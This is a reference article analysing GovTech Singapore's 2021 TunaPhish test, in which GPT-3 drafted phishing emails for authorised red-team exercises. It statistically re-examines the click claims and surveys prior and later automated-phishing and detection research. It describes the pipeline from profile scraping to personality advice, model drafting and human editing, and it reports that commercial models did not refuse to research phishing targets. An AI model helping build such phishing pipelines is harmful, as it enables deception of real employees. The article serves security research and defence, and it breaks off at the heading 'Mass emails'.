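# GovTech Singapore's 2021 test of phishing emails written with GPT-3

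## The 2021 talks and how the pipeline worked

In 2021 four security specialists at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, to write phishing emails. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give up data or open a file. The team called its system TunaPhish and, in three authorised exercises, compared its emails with ones that security staff had written by hand.

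The published counts support a narrower claim than the one people usually repeat, that the AI wrote better phishing emails than the humans did. The usual version is close to the team's own wording. In *Turing in a Box*, their abstract for the security conference Black Hat USA, Tan and Lim (2021) wrote that AI-generated content "outperformed those that were manually created by Red Team operators". When the team sent one message to a whole group, the AI-drafted version drew more clicks than the hand-written one in two exercises out of three. The personalised emails did best, but they had no hand-written counterpart. A person selected and edited what GPT-3 produced, so all the AI emails are more accurately described as "AI-drafted".

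### The authors and the two talks

The authors are Eugene Lim, Glenice Tan, Tan Kee Hock and Timothy Lee. Lim led the research, according to his speaker biography, CS Hub's *Eugene Lim*. In the opening slides of *Turing in a Box*, their Black Hat presentation, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) introduced themselves as specialists in fields such as application security, red teaming and social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines). None of the four listed machine learning. They also put a notice on the title page against attributing the material to any entity, so the test is best treated as the work of GovTech staff rather than an official agency finding.

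The title page is dated 6 August 2021, the day after the conference ended. InfoconDB's archived schedule, *Black Hat USA 2021*, lists the talk at 10:20 on Thursday 5 August, the last day, in the same slot as another talk on misusing GPT-3, for disinformation. It was already 6 August in Singapore by then, which may fully explain the discrepancy. The schedule names all four authors as presenters, but SC Media's trade press report on the session, *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input*, quotes only Lim (under the name "Lin") and Lee, and states that the other two contributed to the project but did not present. SC Media's report is better evidence on this point because it was written after the event.

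The second talk, "Hacking Humans with AI as a Service", was given on 6 August at the hacker convention DEF CON 29. InfoconDB's *Hacking Humans with AI as a Service* (2021) lists Lim, Glenice Tan and Tan Kee Hock as the speakers and thanks Lee as a contributing author. *DEF CON 29 Main Stage* (Handelman, 2021), a blog post sharing the convention's video, credits the same three. Besides the slides, a white paper survives from Black Hat, and the abstract and a recording survive from DEF CON. TIB's *Hacking Humans with AI as a Service* makes the recording available under an open licence.

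### What a red team does, and which parts the pipeline took over

A red team is a group of staff authorised to attack their own or a client's organisation to test its defences. Phishing is one of its routine methods. In mass phishing, the team sends the same message to everyone in a group, though it may adapt the message to their organisation. In spear phishing, it writes each message for one recipient. Spear phishing takes far more work because someone has to research every target first, and the GovTech team wanted to reduce that work.

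An exercise like this has roughly five phases. The context phase includes choosing a pretext, the story used to justify a phishing message's request.

| Phase | By hand | With TunaPhish |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An operator finds and reads public profiles | Public profiles and posts go into an analysis service |
| Context | An operator judges how to approach the person | The service supplies advice on tone; people still set the pretext |
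| Writing | An operator writes the email | GPT-3 writes a draft; a person selects and edits |
| Sending and recording | Phishing-simulation software | The same kind of software |
| Feedback | The team retrains operators and revises its playbook | The team adjusts the pipeline |

The AI therefore worked in the middle of the process, on context and writing. Software had long handled the sending, and Lim and colleagues emphasized how easily a text-generating service would plug into Gophish, an open-source tool that red teams already used to run simulated campaigns. The last row shows people doing a different job more than it shows automation. Tan and Lim named context building and intelligence gathering among the "higher-value work" for which the pipeline freed their colleagues. This does not quite match the slides, which list context generation as one of the steps the AI speeds up. Both are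 probably true, with the software handling how to address a person and people still deciding what to approach them about.

### From a public profile to an edited email

Both AI components were AI as a service, meaning models that a company runs and others use over the internet without training or hosting their own. The first came from Humantic AI, which sells personality analysis to sales and recruitment departments. A salesperson about to write to a stranger can use it to find out whether that person is likely to prefer, say, figures or small talk. On its sales page, *IBM Watson alternative*, the company lists the inputs it accepts, including plain text, a Twitter username and a LinkedIn profile address. The customer gets back scores on the "Big Five", the personality traits most used in academic psychology, and advice on communicating with the person.

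The GovTech team fed this service LinkedIn profiles, Twitter profiles and blog posts. The slides use Lim himself as the example. The service rated him high on calculation and steadiness, and predicted that he would pay close attention to detail and plan ahead. Its advice was still meant for selling, and included telling him how one's offer compared with the competition on features and price. The team turned the output into a few plain sentences about where the target worked and how to address him. This version leaves out the sales advice, but its remaining advice conflicts, recommending both a personal tone and a formal one.

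It is hard to tell how much this step contributed, because the exercises included no personalised emails written without the personality advice. A recipient who clicked might have responded to the tone, or just to seeing a familiar employer and job title. Humantic AI says in its developer documentation that most of its attributes are 80 to 100 per cent accurate, but that is the company's own figure. According to SC Media, Lim told the Black Hat audience that Humantic AI was one of many such services and that others could have taken its place.

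The pipeline then passed the plain sentences to GPT-3, along with an instruction stating whom the email should appear to come from and what it should ask for. OpenAI offered several versions of the model. Davinci was the most capable, but it was slower and more expensive than the smaller Ada, Babbage and Curie. The team chose a beta version of Davinci that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions in ordinary language.

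That extra training made the plain-sentence approach practical. OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 to predict the next word in text from the internet, not to do what a user asks, as it explained in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Users had to write careful prompts, often with examples for the model to continue. For the instruction-following models, OpenAI had people write demonstrations of good answers and rank the model's attempts, then used both to adjust the model. The people who did the ranking later preferred the answers of an instruction-following model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That comparison used later versions than the GovTech team's, but OpenAI had an early instruction-following model running by January 2021.

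The quality of the drafts surprised the team, but they contained errors it had to fix. Lim and colleagues called the initial outputs "impressive but unreliable" on a slide that reproduces a sample. The sample email, supposedly from a personnel department, asks the recipient to complete a privacy form. The instructions had mentioned only that the target was in Singapore, but the draft cited Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act and listed the benefits of complying. It also contained a realistic link to a page that did not exist. The deadline it set fell in September 2018, nearly three years before the talk, and the weekday did not match the date. A redaction appeared in place of the sender's address.

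GPT-3 had no calendar and could not look up web addresses, so it produced dates and links that resembled those in its training text. The redacted email address probably came from the training text too, since many websites hide addresses behind a placeholder to keep them from spammers. According to SC Media, Lim thought a reader could take the redaction for an honest mistake by a human writer. The date error was more serious, and the team noted on the slide that it could tip off the target.

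The final step was therefore for a person to choose among the drafts and correct them. The abstracts for both talks describe emails that the pipeline "automatically" personalised, which is a fair description of the personalisation. But the recipients' clicks measure the combined work of GPT-3 and an experienced red-team operator, who knew what a convincing phishing email looks like and could discard the drafts that were not convincing. The slides don't state how many drafts the team discarded or how long the editing took. Lim said at Black Hat that the pipeline saved manpower and time. Correcting a date is plausibly quicker than researching a stranger and writing to him from scratch, but the slides list the saving without giving the hours. Lim also claimed that the quality of the work no longer depended on each operator's skills and habits, which seems true of the first draft but less so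 of the edited one.

### Access, prices and the case for a rented model

The references in the DEF CON abstract include a 2016 project by J. Seymour and P. Tully that automated spear phishing on Twitter. In 2021, the GovTech team could use existing services for the difficult parts. In the abstract, as InfoconDB reproduces it, the team said it aimed to emulate techniques open even to "low-skilled, limited resource actors", using a mixture of paid and free services.

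For that purpose, the way OpenAI offered GPT-3 mattered more than the model's size. MIT Technology Review's 2020 article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* contrasts its 175 billion parameters with the 1.5 billion of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before. Bigger models are harder for a small team to run. OpenAI (2020) gave this as one reason for selling access through a programming interface instead of releasing the model, because only larger companies could have afforded to operate it. Customers sent a passage of text through the interface, which OpenAI described as "text in, text out", and received a continuation.

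Lim and colleagues supported the argument with a table of costs. It listed training GPT-2 as taking a week or more and $43,000 on specialised hardware, and training GPT-3 as taking $4.6 million, or 355 years on a single graphics processor. A request to the GPT-3 interface took less than a minute and cost six cents per 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which OpenAI measured use. The comparison somewhat overstates the interface's advantage, because the first two entries are for making a model and the third is for using one. Anyone could already download GPT-2 ready-made, but a downloaded model needs suitable hardware, somebody who knows how to set it up, and often further training before it is good at a given task. Four security specialists could skip all of that by using the interface, and in principle so could a criminal.

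The prices were low for this use. The interface was free for the first two months after its launch in June 2020, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, and OpenAI introduced monthly plans on 1 October. Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) listed them as 100,000 tokens for free, two million for $100 or ten million for $400, with both the customer's text and the model's reply counting towards the total. The free allowance lasted three months at most, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap*. The six-cent rate on the slides applied to Davinci until September 2022, when it fell to two cents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*.

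A 300-word email, with its instructions, uses perhaps 500 tokens. At six cents per 1,000 tokens, each draft would cost three cents, and the free allowance would have covered about two hundred drafts. A phishing exercise needs a few hundred texts at most. Some developers did find GPT-3 expensive. The owner of one popular website wrote in a Reddit post, quoted by Synced, that he faced a bill of at least $4,000 a month, but he was serving hundreds of thousands of requests from the public.

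Getting access to GPT-3 was harder than paying for it. OpenAI reviewed applications before admitting users to a private beta, and its rules barred spam and intentional deception. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* cites the company as saying that tens of thousands of developers had access by March 2021. A low-skilled attacker trying to copy TunaPhish in the week of the talks would still have had to apply and wait, or find a less careful supplier. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November, a little over three months after the talks (OpenAI, 2021).

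## The phishing test: design, results and weaknesses

The GovTech team ran its test inside three red-team exercises between February and April 2021. The exercises, labelled A, B and C on Lim and colleagues' slides, targeted 25, 117 and 10 people respectively, or 152 in all. Each began with a mass stage, in which everyone received the same email. The team then tried to get login details from the people who had clicked, whom the slides call "susceptible victims".

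This order makes sense for an attacker. Writing to one person at a time takes effort even with TunaPhish, and an easily sent mass email identifies the people most likely to fall for a targeted one.

In each exercise of the mass stage, the team sent a hand-written email first and an AI-drafted one, with a different pretext, some weeks later. The slides list the same number of targets for both emails in every exercise, so the same people probably received both. The team counted how many recipients clicked the link and how many of those then submitted data through the form behind it.

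Accounts differ on who the recipients were. SC Media calls them volunteers, which suggests they had signed up for a study. The team's white paper, which is the better source, describes authorised engagements whose clients the team had notified. The DEF CON abstract, as InfoconDB reproduces it, also refers to "authorized phishing campaigns". An organisation that commissions a phishing exercise agrees to it on behalf of its staff, and the exercise would be of little use if the staff were expecting the email. This strengthens the test, because people who know they are in a phishing study may read their email more carefully than usual.

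### The counts

The table shows the white paper's click counts. The percentages, the bottom row, and the probabilities, ranges and sample sizes given below are this reference's calculations from the team's counts.

| Exercise | People targeted | Clicked the human mass email | Clicked the AI-drafted mass email | Clicked a personalised AI-drafted email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 |
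| B | 117 | 11 (9.4%) | 10 (8.5%) | 1 of 10 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 2 (20%) | 0 of 2 |
| All | 152 | 11 (7.2%) | 17 (11.2%) | 4 of 17 |

In exercise A, four of the five people who clicked the AI-drafted mass email also submitted data.

At Black Hat, according to SC Media, Lim said that the AI pipeline "significantly outperformed" the manual workflow in two engagements out of three. That count is correct, but it gives each exercise equal weight, and the AI's two wins came in the small exercises, which had 35 targets in total. Exercise B had more than three-quarters of all the targets, and the human-written email got one more click there. Across all three exercises, the AI-written emails got six more clicks than the human-written ones.

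SC Media also reports two much larger figures from the talk. Personalisation took the AI pipeline to "up to 60% clicks", and up to 80% of people went on to fill out a form field. The 60% is three out of five people in exercise A. The 80% is four out of five people in the same exercise who had already clicked. As shares of the 25 people the team originally targeted, these results are 12% and 16%. Both figures are also the best from the three exercises. The personalised emails drew one click from ten people in exercise B and none from two in exercise C.

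### Could the AI's lead be chance?

If the same people received both mass emails, the natural check is an exact paired test, which counts only the people who clicked one email but not the other. If the emails were equally tempting, each of those people would be as likely to have clicked the human's email as the AI's.

In exercise A there were five such people, and all five had clicked the AI-drafted email. Five coin tosses all land the same way up once in 16 attempts on average, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the emails were equally effective, is 0.0625. This is just above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Treating the recipients as two separate groups of 25 gives a similar p-value, about 0.05. Exercise C, with two clicks against none, gives 0.5, and in exercise B the two emails differed by only one click.

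Pooling the exercises is harder because the totals for exercise B don't include how many people clicked both emails. If nobody did, the pooled comparison is 17 people who clicked only the AI's email against 11 who clicked only the human one, and p is about 0.35. If all ten people who clicked the AI's email in exercise B also clicked the human one, the pooled comparison is seven against one, and p is about 0.07.

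The true value is probably near the top of that range. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large American research university, using 192,840 records, each covering one email delivered to one employee. People who had clicked one test email clicked the next 20.0% of the time. If that rate held in exercise B, about two of the 11 people who clicked the human-written email would also have clicked the AI-written one, and the pooled p would be about 0.31. A gap this large would then occur by chance in nearly one test out of three.

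The only reason to pool exercises A and C and leave out the largest exercise is that the AI's emails got more clicks in those two. Pooling them gives a more favourable result of seven clicks to none (p ≈ 0.016), but a test on exercises chosen for their results will nearly always look impressive.

A test with separate groups would need roughly 840 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 7.2% and 11.2%. But more recipients would not solve the more basic problem that the team used only one email of each kind per exercise. The 117 people in exercise B all reacted to the same two emails. Their responses could show fairly well which of those two was more tempting, but very little about AI-drafted emails in general. For that question, the sample is three pairs of emails. Even if the AI's email had done better in all three, the same coin-toss reasoning would give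 a p-value of 0.25.

Click rates also vary a great deal from one email to another. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten different test emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. The least effective email drew clicks from 1 to 2% of recipients and the most effective from over 30%. The widest gap in the GovTech test, between 20% and zero, is smaller than that. Dameff, who co-wrote the study, said in the 2025 Black Hat talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!"

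The zeros for the human emails are somewhat suspect for the same reason. In the healthcare study, the median email got clicks from about 10% of its recipients. An email with that click rate would get no clicks from 25 people about 7% of the time, and none from ten people about 35% of the time. So the human email in exercise A, written by one operator, was either somewhat unlucky or rather weak, and a weak email would be easy for the AI to beat.

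### Why the test does not compare spear phishing

According to the slides, the pipeline "performed well at spear phishing where it added personalization". The test can't establish that the AI's spear phishing was better than a human's, because the humans wrote no spear phishing emails. Their second-stage emails were mass emails, and the team left them out of its comparison.

Lim and colleagues attribute this to the human emails' poor results in the mass stage. The explanation works for exercises A and C, where nobody had clicked the human email and the team therefore had no susceptible victims to write to. It works less well for exercise B, where eleven people had clicked the human email, one more than had clicked the AI's. An operator could have researched those eleven people and written to each by hand. The sample would have been tiny, but comparing eleven hand-written spear-phishing emails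 with ten AI-drafted ones would have been the right test, and it is the one most people assume took place when they read that AI outperformed humans at targeted phishing.

The figures also don't show how much personalisation added. The personalised emails went to 17 people, all of whom had just clicked the AI's mass email. Such people are more likely to fall for almost any phishing email. At Hydari and colleagues' university, people who had not clicked one test email clicked the next 9.3% of the time, less than half the rate of those who had. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people, such as technical confidence or pressure at work.

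If the university's 20.0% repeat rate held in the GovTech test, an ordinary test email with no personalisation would get three or four clicks from 17 earlier clickers. The personalised emails got four clicks. The prediction is rough, since it applies a rate from a university in the United States to Singaporean red-team clients, but it shows that little of the result needs personalisation to explain it.

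Three clicks out of five in exercise A are compatible with a true click rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. For all 17 people, the range is about 7% to 50%. At a repeat rate of 20%, three or more out of five would happen only about 6% of the time, which is a point in the pipeline's favour if exercise A is taken alone. But the other two exercises produced one click from 12 people, which is lower than the repeat rate would predict, and there is no obvious reason to trust the five over the 12.

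A proper test would have randomly assigned people who had not already clicked anything to receive a personalised AI email, a personalised human email or an unpersonalised one. Later studies have made that kind of comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding et al., 2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked in both the AI and the human expert groups, against 12% for a control email.

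### Other differences between the emails

The mass-stage comparison has further weaknesses, and they do not all favour the same side.

**Order.** Every recipient saw the human email first, which probably put the AI email at a slight disadvantage. People who had recently spotted a phishing email, or heard colleagues discussing one, might be more alert a few weeks later. But in Ho and colleagues' trial, people who received training after failing a test did only about 2% better on later emails than people who received none.

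The order may even have helped the AI slightly. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking one test email and seeing the training page that follows raises the chance of clicking the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that people may grow bolder when a mistake has no consequences. But only 11 people in the GovTech test clicked the human email, so even the higher estimate would add less than one click to the AI's total. Neither effect is nearly large enough to decide the result.

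The emails' different pretexts are a much more serious problem. A message about a staff benefit would draw a different number of clicks from one about a compliance form, whoever wrote them. People chose the pretexts in both workflows, so some of the difference between the emails may reflect those choices and not GPT-3's writing. This could have helped either side. However, the human emails went out first, and nobody fell for the ones in exercises A and C. The team could have seen these results before choosing the pretexts for the AI emails, which makes an advantage for the AI somewhat more likely.

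GovTech could have controlled for both pretext and order by using the same pretext in both versions and sending each version to a randomly chosen half of each group. In their trial, Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to groups, and each person received only one of the month's emails.

The operator's editing of the drafts favours the AI if the question is whether GPT-3 could write better phishing emails than a person. It introduces no bias if the question is whether an operator does better with GPT-3 than without it, because editing is then part of the method. The test came closer to answering the second question, which is also more useful to a red team. The first matters more for judging what a low-skilled attacker could do, since such a person might not notice a deadline three years in the past in a draft.

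The AI's emails linked to a new web domain that browsers flagged as unsafe, which clearly worked against them. Lim and colleagues mention this alongside the spear-phishing results. The browser warning appears between the click and the page, so the victim can back out before entering any data. Depending on how the software records visits, the warning may also stop a click from being counted. The AI's emails might therefore have done better with a domain that browsers trusted, particularly on submissions. The flag was unrelated to the quality of the writing, since a human-written email with the same link would have triggered the same warning. But a real attacker also has to use domains that browsers may block, so the lower figure is perhaps more realistic.

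The team said it had saved labour but did not report how many hours. The exercises could not have provided a direct comparison for spear phishing, where the saving should be greatest, because no operator researched a target and wrote a personalised email by hand. Leaving out the time spent choosing and correcting the AI's drafts would overstate the saving.

These effects can't be combined into a corrected score. The flagged domain probably reduced the AI's clicks and the editing probably increased them, while the pretexts could have had a larger effect than either, in an uncertain direction. The lead was only six clicks, so a different pretext in one exercise could have reversed the overall result.

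### The team's caveats and the planned second round

The slides include several qualifications that are missing from the conference abstract, which is much easier to quote. The slide on the mass-stage results opens with "Despite testing limitations", although it goes on to say that the AI pipeline did better than the manual workflow. The slides also disclose the flagged domain, the unreliable drafts and the exclusion of the human second stage. A table gives the number of targets for every stage, including the five, ten and two people who received personalised emails, so readers could see how few people the 60% figure was based on.

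The team said in the white paper that it planned a second round of tests, but it does not appear to have published one. GovTech's chapter on its 2023 AI security work, in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2023* (2024), describes tests of the security of AI systems, none of which involved sending AI-written emails to people. In one, staff used a language model to attack another, looking for leaks of sensitive data and other misbehaviour. In others, they planted a hidden trigger word in a model, tried to reconstruct the images a classifier had learned from, and altered pictures so that software would misidentify them.

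The team may have run further phishing exercises, since red teams usually don't publish theirs. The published evidence since then has come from other groups, some with far more participants. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested spear phishing on 7,700 people.

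## What the test showed about misuse, and the defences proposed

The GovTech test showed that people could misuse a commercial language model to phish an organisation's staff, and it gave a rough idea of how well this worked. The recipients were real employees, but the test does not document a crime because their organisations had authorised the emails. People chose the targets, pretexts and drafts, so the AI was not acting on its own.

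The test didn't measure how often criminals were using language models in 2021. The best evidence from around that time suggests they rarely were. OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), named phishing as a possible misuse. On forums where people discuss fraud and malware, OpenAI's researchers had seen plenty of talk about misuse after GPT-2 came out in 2019, but few experiments since then and no successful deployments. Skilled, well-funded groups don't usually discuss their operations in public, so OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change in those groups' behaviour. The analysts thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because there had been "no convincing demonstration" that they were significantly better than existing ways of producing text.

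The GovTech test was at most half of such a demonstration. A lead of six clicks is too small to establish that GPT-3's emails were better. But a phisher can still benefit if GPT-3's emails are only as good and take less work to write. In its paper, OpenAI expected language models to make attacks cheaper, but it also expected people to remain a bottleneck, because even a bot that was coherent 99% of the time would need someone to catch the other 1%. GovTech's operators had to do at least that much checking, judging by the sample email, which gave a 2018 deadline that had already passed.

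### Earlier work on automated phishing

Automated phishing was at least five years old by the time of the test, although people often describe the test as an early case of AI phishing. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully (2016) credit the first proof of concept for generating phishing emails to Honey-Phish, a project by Robbie Gallagher that targeted phishers. It used a Markov model, which picks each word according to how often that word follows the previous one in its training text. Because the model ignored all earlier words, its English was noticeably odd. Honey-Phish sent 41 emails, and only two phishers responded.

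Seymour and Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, moved the idea to Twitter, where posts were short and readers tolerated bad grammar. Their program, SNAP_R, grouped users by their profiles and activity to pick out those who seemed vulnerable or valuable. It then found a topic each target often posted about and the hour when they were most active. A text generator wrote a post on that topic, and the program sent it with a link when the target was likely to be active. One version of the generator was a Markov model built from the target's own posts. The other was a neural network, trained on phishing examples, Reddit submissions and tweets, that could keep track of context from earlier in a sentence.

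Seymour and Tully reported a success rate of "between 30% and 66%" in a test on 90 users. According to the slides for their Black Hat talk, the range is wide because it was unclear who was clicking. The lower figure counts the 27 clicks attributed to Twitter's own link service. The higher figure includes clicks of unknown origin, some of which may have come from bots.

The slides also describe a two-hour contest between SNAP_R and a person. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks (roughly 25%), while the program reached 819 and got 275 (roughly 34%). But the person was copying and pasting messages under different hashtags, so, like GovTech's test, the contest did not compare machine-written messages with hand-written spear phishing. The program had a clearer advantage in speed, sending nearly seven tweets a minute.

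SNAP_R thus automated more of the attack than TunaPhish did, and got many more clicks. But it required expertise, because its developers had to assemble more than two million tweets and train a network for five and a half days. The computing would have cost only about $86 at the 65 cents an hour given on their slides. GPT-3 mainly removed the need for that expertise, which may have mattered more to an unskilled attacker than the large training bills in GovTech's cost comparison.

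Tully returned to Black Hat with Lee Foster to present *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* (2020), which showed that free, ready-made models could, with further training, produce fake portraits, a cloned voice and political posts. They made the posts by training GPT-2 for a few hours on social media messages from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory". They estimated that adapting such a model cost tens of dollars. They did not measure whether the output fooled anyone.

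Before the GovTech talks, other researchers had measured how people reacted to GPT-3's writing, but in disinformation rather than phishing. In May 2021, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested the model on six disinformation tasks. In one, survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, and the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. Lohn and Musser (2021) presented this work in *Disinformation at Scale*, at the same Black Hat conference where the GovTech team spoke. Like GovTech's results, CSET's came from a model and a human editor together, and CSET reported that GPT-3 did best with a skilled operator.

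GovTech's team used a general-purpose commercial model through an interface, without training anything, then sent the resulting emails into workplaces and counted the clicks. None of the earlier projects had done all of that. The test can reasonably be called early if that means early for phishing with a rented language model.

### Who could get access

The team worried most that other suppliers would be less careful than OpenAI. On their slides, Lim and colleagues described OpenAI's controls as strong. Applicants to the beta needed a good use case and waited between five days and six months for a decision. Developers also had to pass a security and risk review before launching a product, and OpenAI monitored for misuse. More than 300 applications were live by then. The review of beta applicants was probably more important against phishing than the pre-launch review, since an attacker has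 no product to launch.

Other companies offered free trials with immediate access to their interfaces, and some did not verify an email address. The slides don't compare how well those companies' models wrote, and an easily obtained model can substitute for GPT-3 only if it can produce a convincing email. The argument was still sound as a forecast, because it required only that good models become common and that some sellers put growth ahead of checking their customers.

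The team drew its proposed defences from the Model AI Governance Framework, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission had published in 2020. They recommended that suppliers and customers keep AI use traceable and open to audit, enforce acceptable-use policies, and keep a "human in the loop" when AI helps to make decisions. Traceability could help investigators link a phishing email to a customer account, provided the supplier knows who the customer is. An acceptable-use policy gives the supplier grounds to close that account, but someone first has to notice the abuse. Human oversight suits an organisation worried about its own AI making bad decisions. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can use human review to improve the emails, as the person in the loop did in TunaPhish.

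Access to such models soon became much easier. When CSET published its report in May 2021, GPT-3 was not open to the public, and the researchers relied on "six months of privileged access", according to InfoconDB's *Disinformation At Scale* (2021). OpenAI dropped its waiting list that November. A year later it launched ChatGPT, which passed 100 million users within two months and had around 800 million a week by late 2025, according to Heiding and colleagues. In January 2023 the security company WithSecure published experiments with GPT-3 that covered phishing, spear phishing and other harms, as insideBIGDATA's *AI-generated texts could increase people's exposure to threats* (2023) reports. WithSecure's researchers said that anyone with an internet connection could now use such a model, according to BetaNews' *AI-generated texts could increase threat exposure*.

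A company with hundreds of millions of users can't examine each person's reasons for signing up, so it has to rely more on the model's refusals and on monitoring. Heiding and colleagues found the refusals inadequate. They got leading commercial models to write phishing emails, and the models never declined to research a target. Czybik and colleagues instead ran openly available models on their own hardware, where no supplier could review the user or keep a log. The GovTech team had been thinking about careless companies, but there may be no company involved when someone uses these models.

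### The GPT-3 text detector

The team also tried to use GPT-3 as a defence. Lim and colleagues cited OpenAI's finding that readers could identify articles written by GPT-3 only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The team therefore extended GLTR, a 2019 tool by Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush that helps a person judge whether a machine wrote a text.

The method relies on people choosing unexpected words more often than language models do. At each point in a sentence, a model gives every possible next word a probability, and when generating text it mostly picks words with a high probability. After "I look forward to hearing from", almost any model will rank "you" as the most likely next word, but a person may write "the plumber" instead.

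The detector passes an existing text through GPT-3 and compares each word with the model's predictions at that point. GLTR uses three measures:

- the probability the model gave to the actual word;
- the word's rank among the predictions;
- the entropy of the predictions, meaning how uncertain the model was about what would come next.

A text looks machine-written if nearly all its words rank high. GPT-3's interface already returned the word probabilities, so the team did not have to train a new classifier. The interface returned them for only the 100 most likely words, which is presumably why the team used the top 100 as its cutoff.

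The team compared samples from four sources: people, GPT-3, GPT-2, and a version of GPT-2 with further training. The human samples used words outside GPT-3's top 100 guesses 7.23 times as often as the GPT-3 samples did, 4.57 times as often as the GPT-2 samples, and 2.88 times as often as those from the further-trained GPT-2. By this measure, GPT-3's text was the easiest to tell from human writing, and the further-trained GPT-2's was the hardest.

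These are differences between averages, and the team published neither an accuracy figure nor a false-alarm rate. Even when averages differ greatly, many individual emails can be hard to classify, especially short ones. If 7% of the words in human emails fell outside the top 100, the figure for GPT-3's emails would be about 1%. A 40-word human email would then contain about three such words on average. But if each word were independent, about one in 18 human emails would contain none, as would about two-thirds of GPT-3's. A rule that flagged every email without such a word would therefore miss about a third of the AI's emails and raise about 55 false alarms for every 1,000 human ones. The 7% is only an assumption, but judging whether the detector would be useful in an office requires a calculation like this.

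Tully and Foster had already found that a detector can be much less accurate on unfamiliar text. A classifier that OpenAI released alongside GPT-2 was over 97% accurate on the model's ordinary output, but only about 78% accurate on output from their further-trained version. Lim and colleagues acknowledged that current tools were "brittle and model-dependent", and thought software would be more useful as an aid to human judgement. Lohn and Musser were more pessimistic, seeing "very little hope" of detecting bots from their writing, and recommended looking for the accounts and networks that spread it.

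Their position has held up better, at least for email. Even a perfect detector of AI text would now flag many harmless messages, because ordinary people use AI to write them, and it would miss every phishing email written without AI.

### Detecting phishing emails in later studies

A more useful filter judges an email's purpose, whoever wrote it. Heiding and colleagues tested this by having language models rate how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones were, counting any score above 50% as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails.

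| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, for real people | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate (false alarms) | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude's 97.25% detection rate depends heavily on the mix of emails. More than four-fifths of the phishing emails were AI-written, and Claude caught all of those. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails, which Heiding and colleagues had expected to be easy to detect. They report that weighting the categories equally barely changes the result, but six of their eight phishing categories are AI-written, so the mix still doesn't resemble a normal inbox. Where most phishing is ordinary, Claude's 81% detection rate on those emails may be the better estimate.

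The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence. With only 18 legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19%, which would make the filter unusable. It is probably far lower, since Claude gave the legitimate emails an average suspicion score of 15 out of 100, compared with 76 or more for every type of phishing. A trial on several thousand real emails would settle the question cheaply, because the researchers estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs between $3 and $9.

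Czybik and colleagues report a far worse result for a filter already in use. Their partner university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system flagged one of 3,949 phishing emails. But the study's sending server was on the filter's whitelist so that the emails would reach staff. The researchers don't explain how they tested the filter, and 3,949 matches neither the number of emails sent nor the number delivered, in total or in any group. The filter failed almost completely if they tested the emails separately with the whitelist off, but the whitelist may explain most of the result if they counted warnings during the campaign. Until that is clear, the figure shouldn't be used to measure how well commercial filters detect AI phishing.

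The GovTech team advised individual organisations to provide a button for reporting suspicious emails, issue guidelines on common tricks, and train staff. To support the training, they cited a 2016 report by PhishMe, a company that sold phishing simulations, which found that staff became less susceptible after four simulations. The randomised healthcare trial by Ho and colleagues found only about a 2% benefit, so training looks like the weakest part of the advice. Czybik and colleagues also call the evidence on training mixed. They would still teach staff about personalised phishing, but they put more trust in measures that limit the damage after someone clicks, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving each account access only to what its owner needs.

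## Later experiments comparing AI and human phishing emails

The 2021 claim that AI outperformed humans combined three separate questions: whether AI writes better mass emails, whether personalising an email gets more clicks, and whether AI personalises as well as a person does. In later experiments, AI has roughly caught up with people at writing mass emails. Personalisation does seem to help, though probably by less than published figures show. In the one large academic test that compared AI and human spear phishing directly, the human did more than twice as well, but the AI models were small and the human emails cost far more to produce.

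### Mass emails

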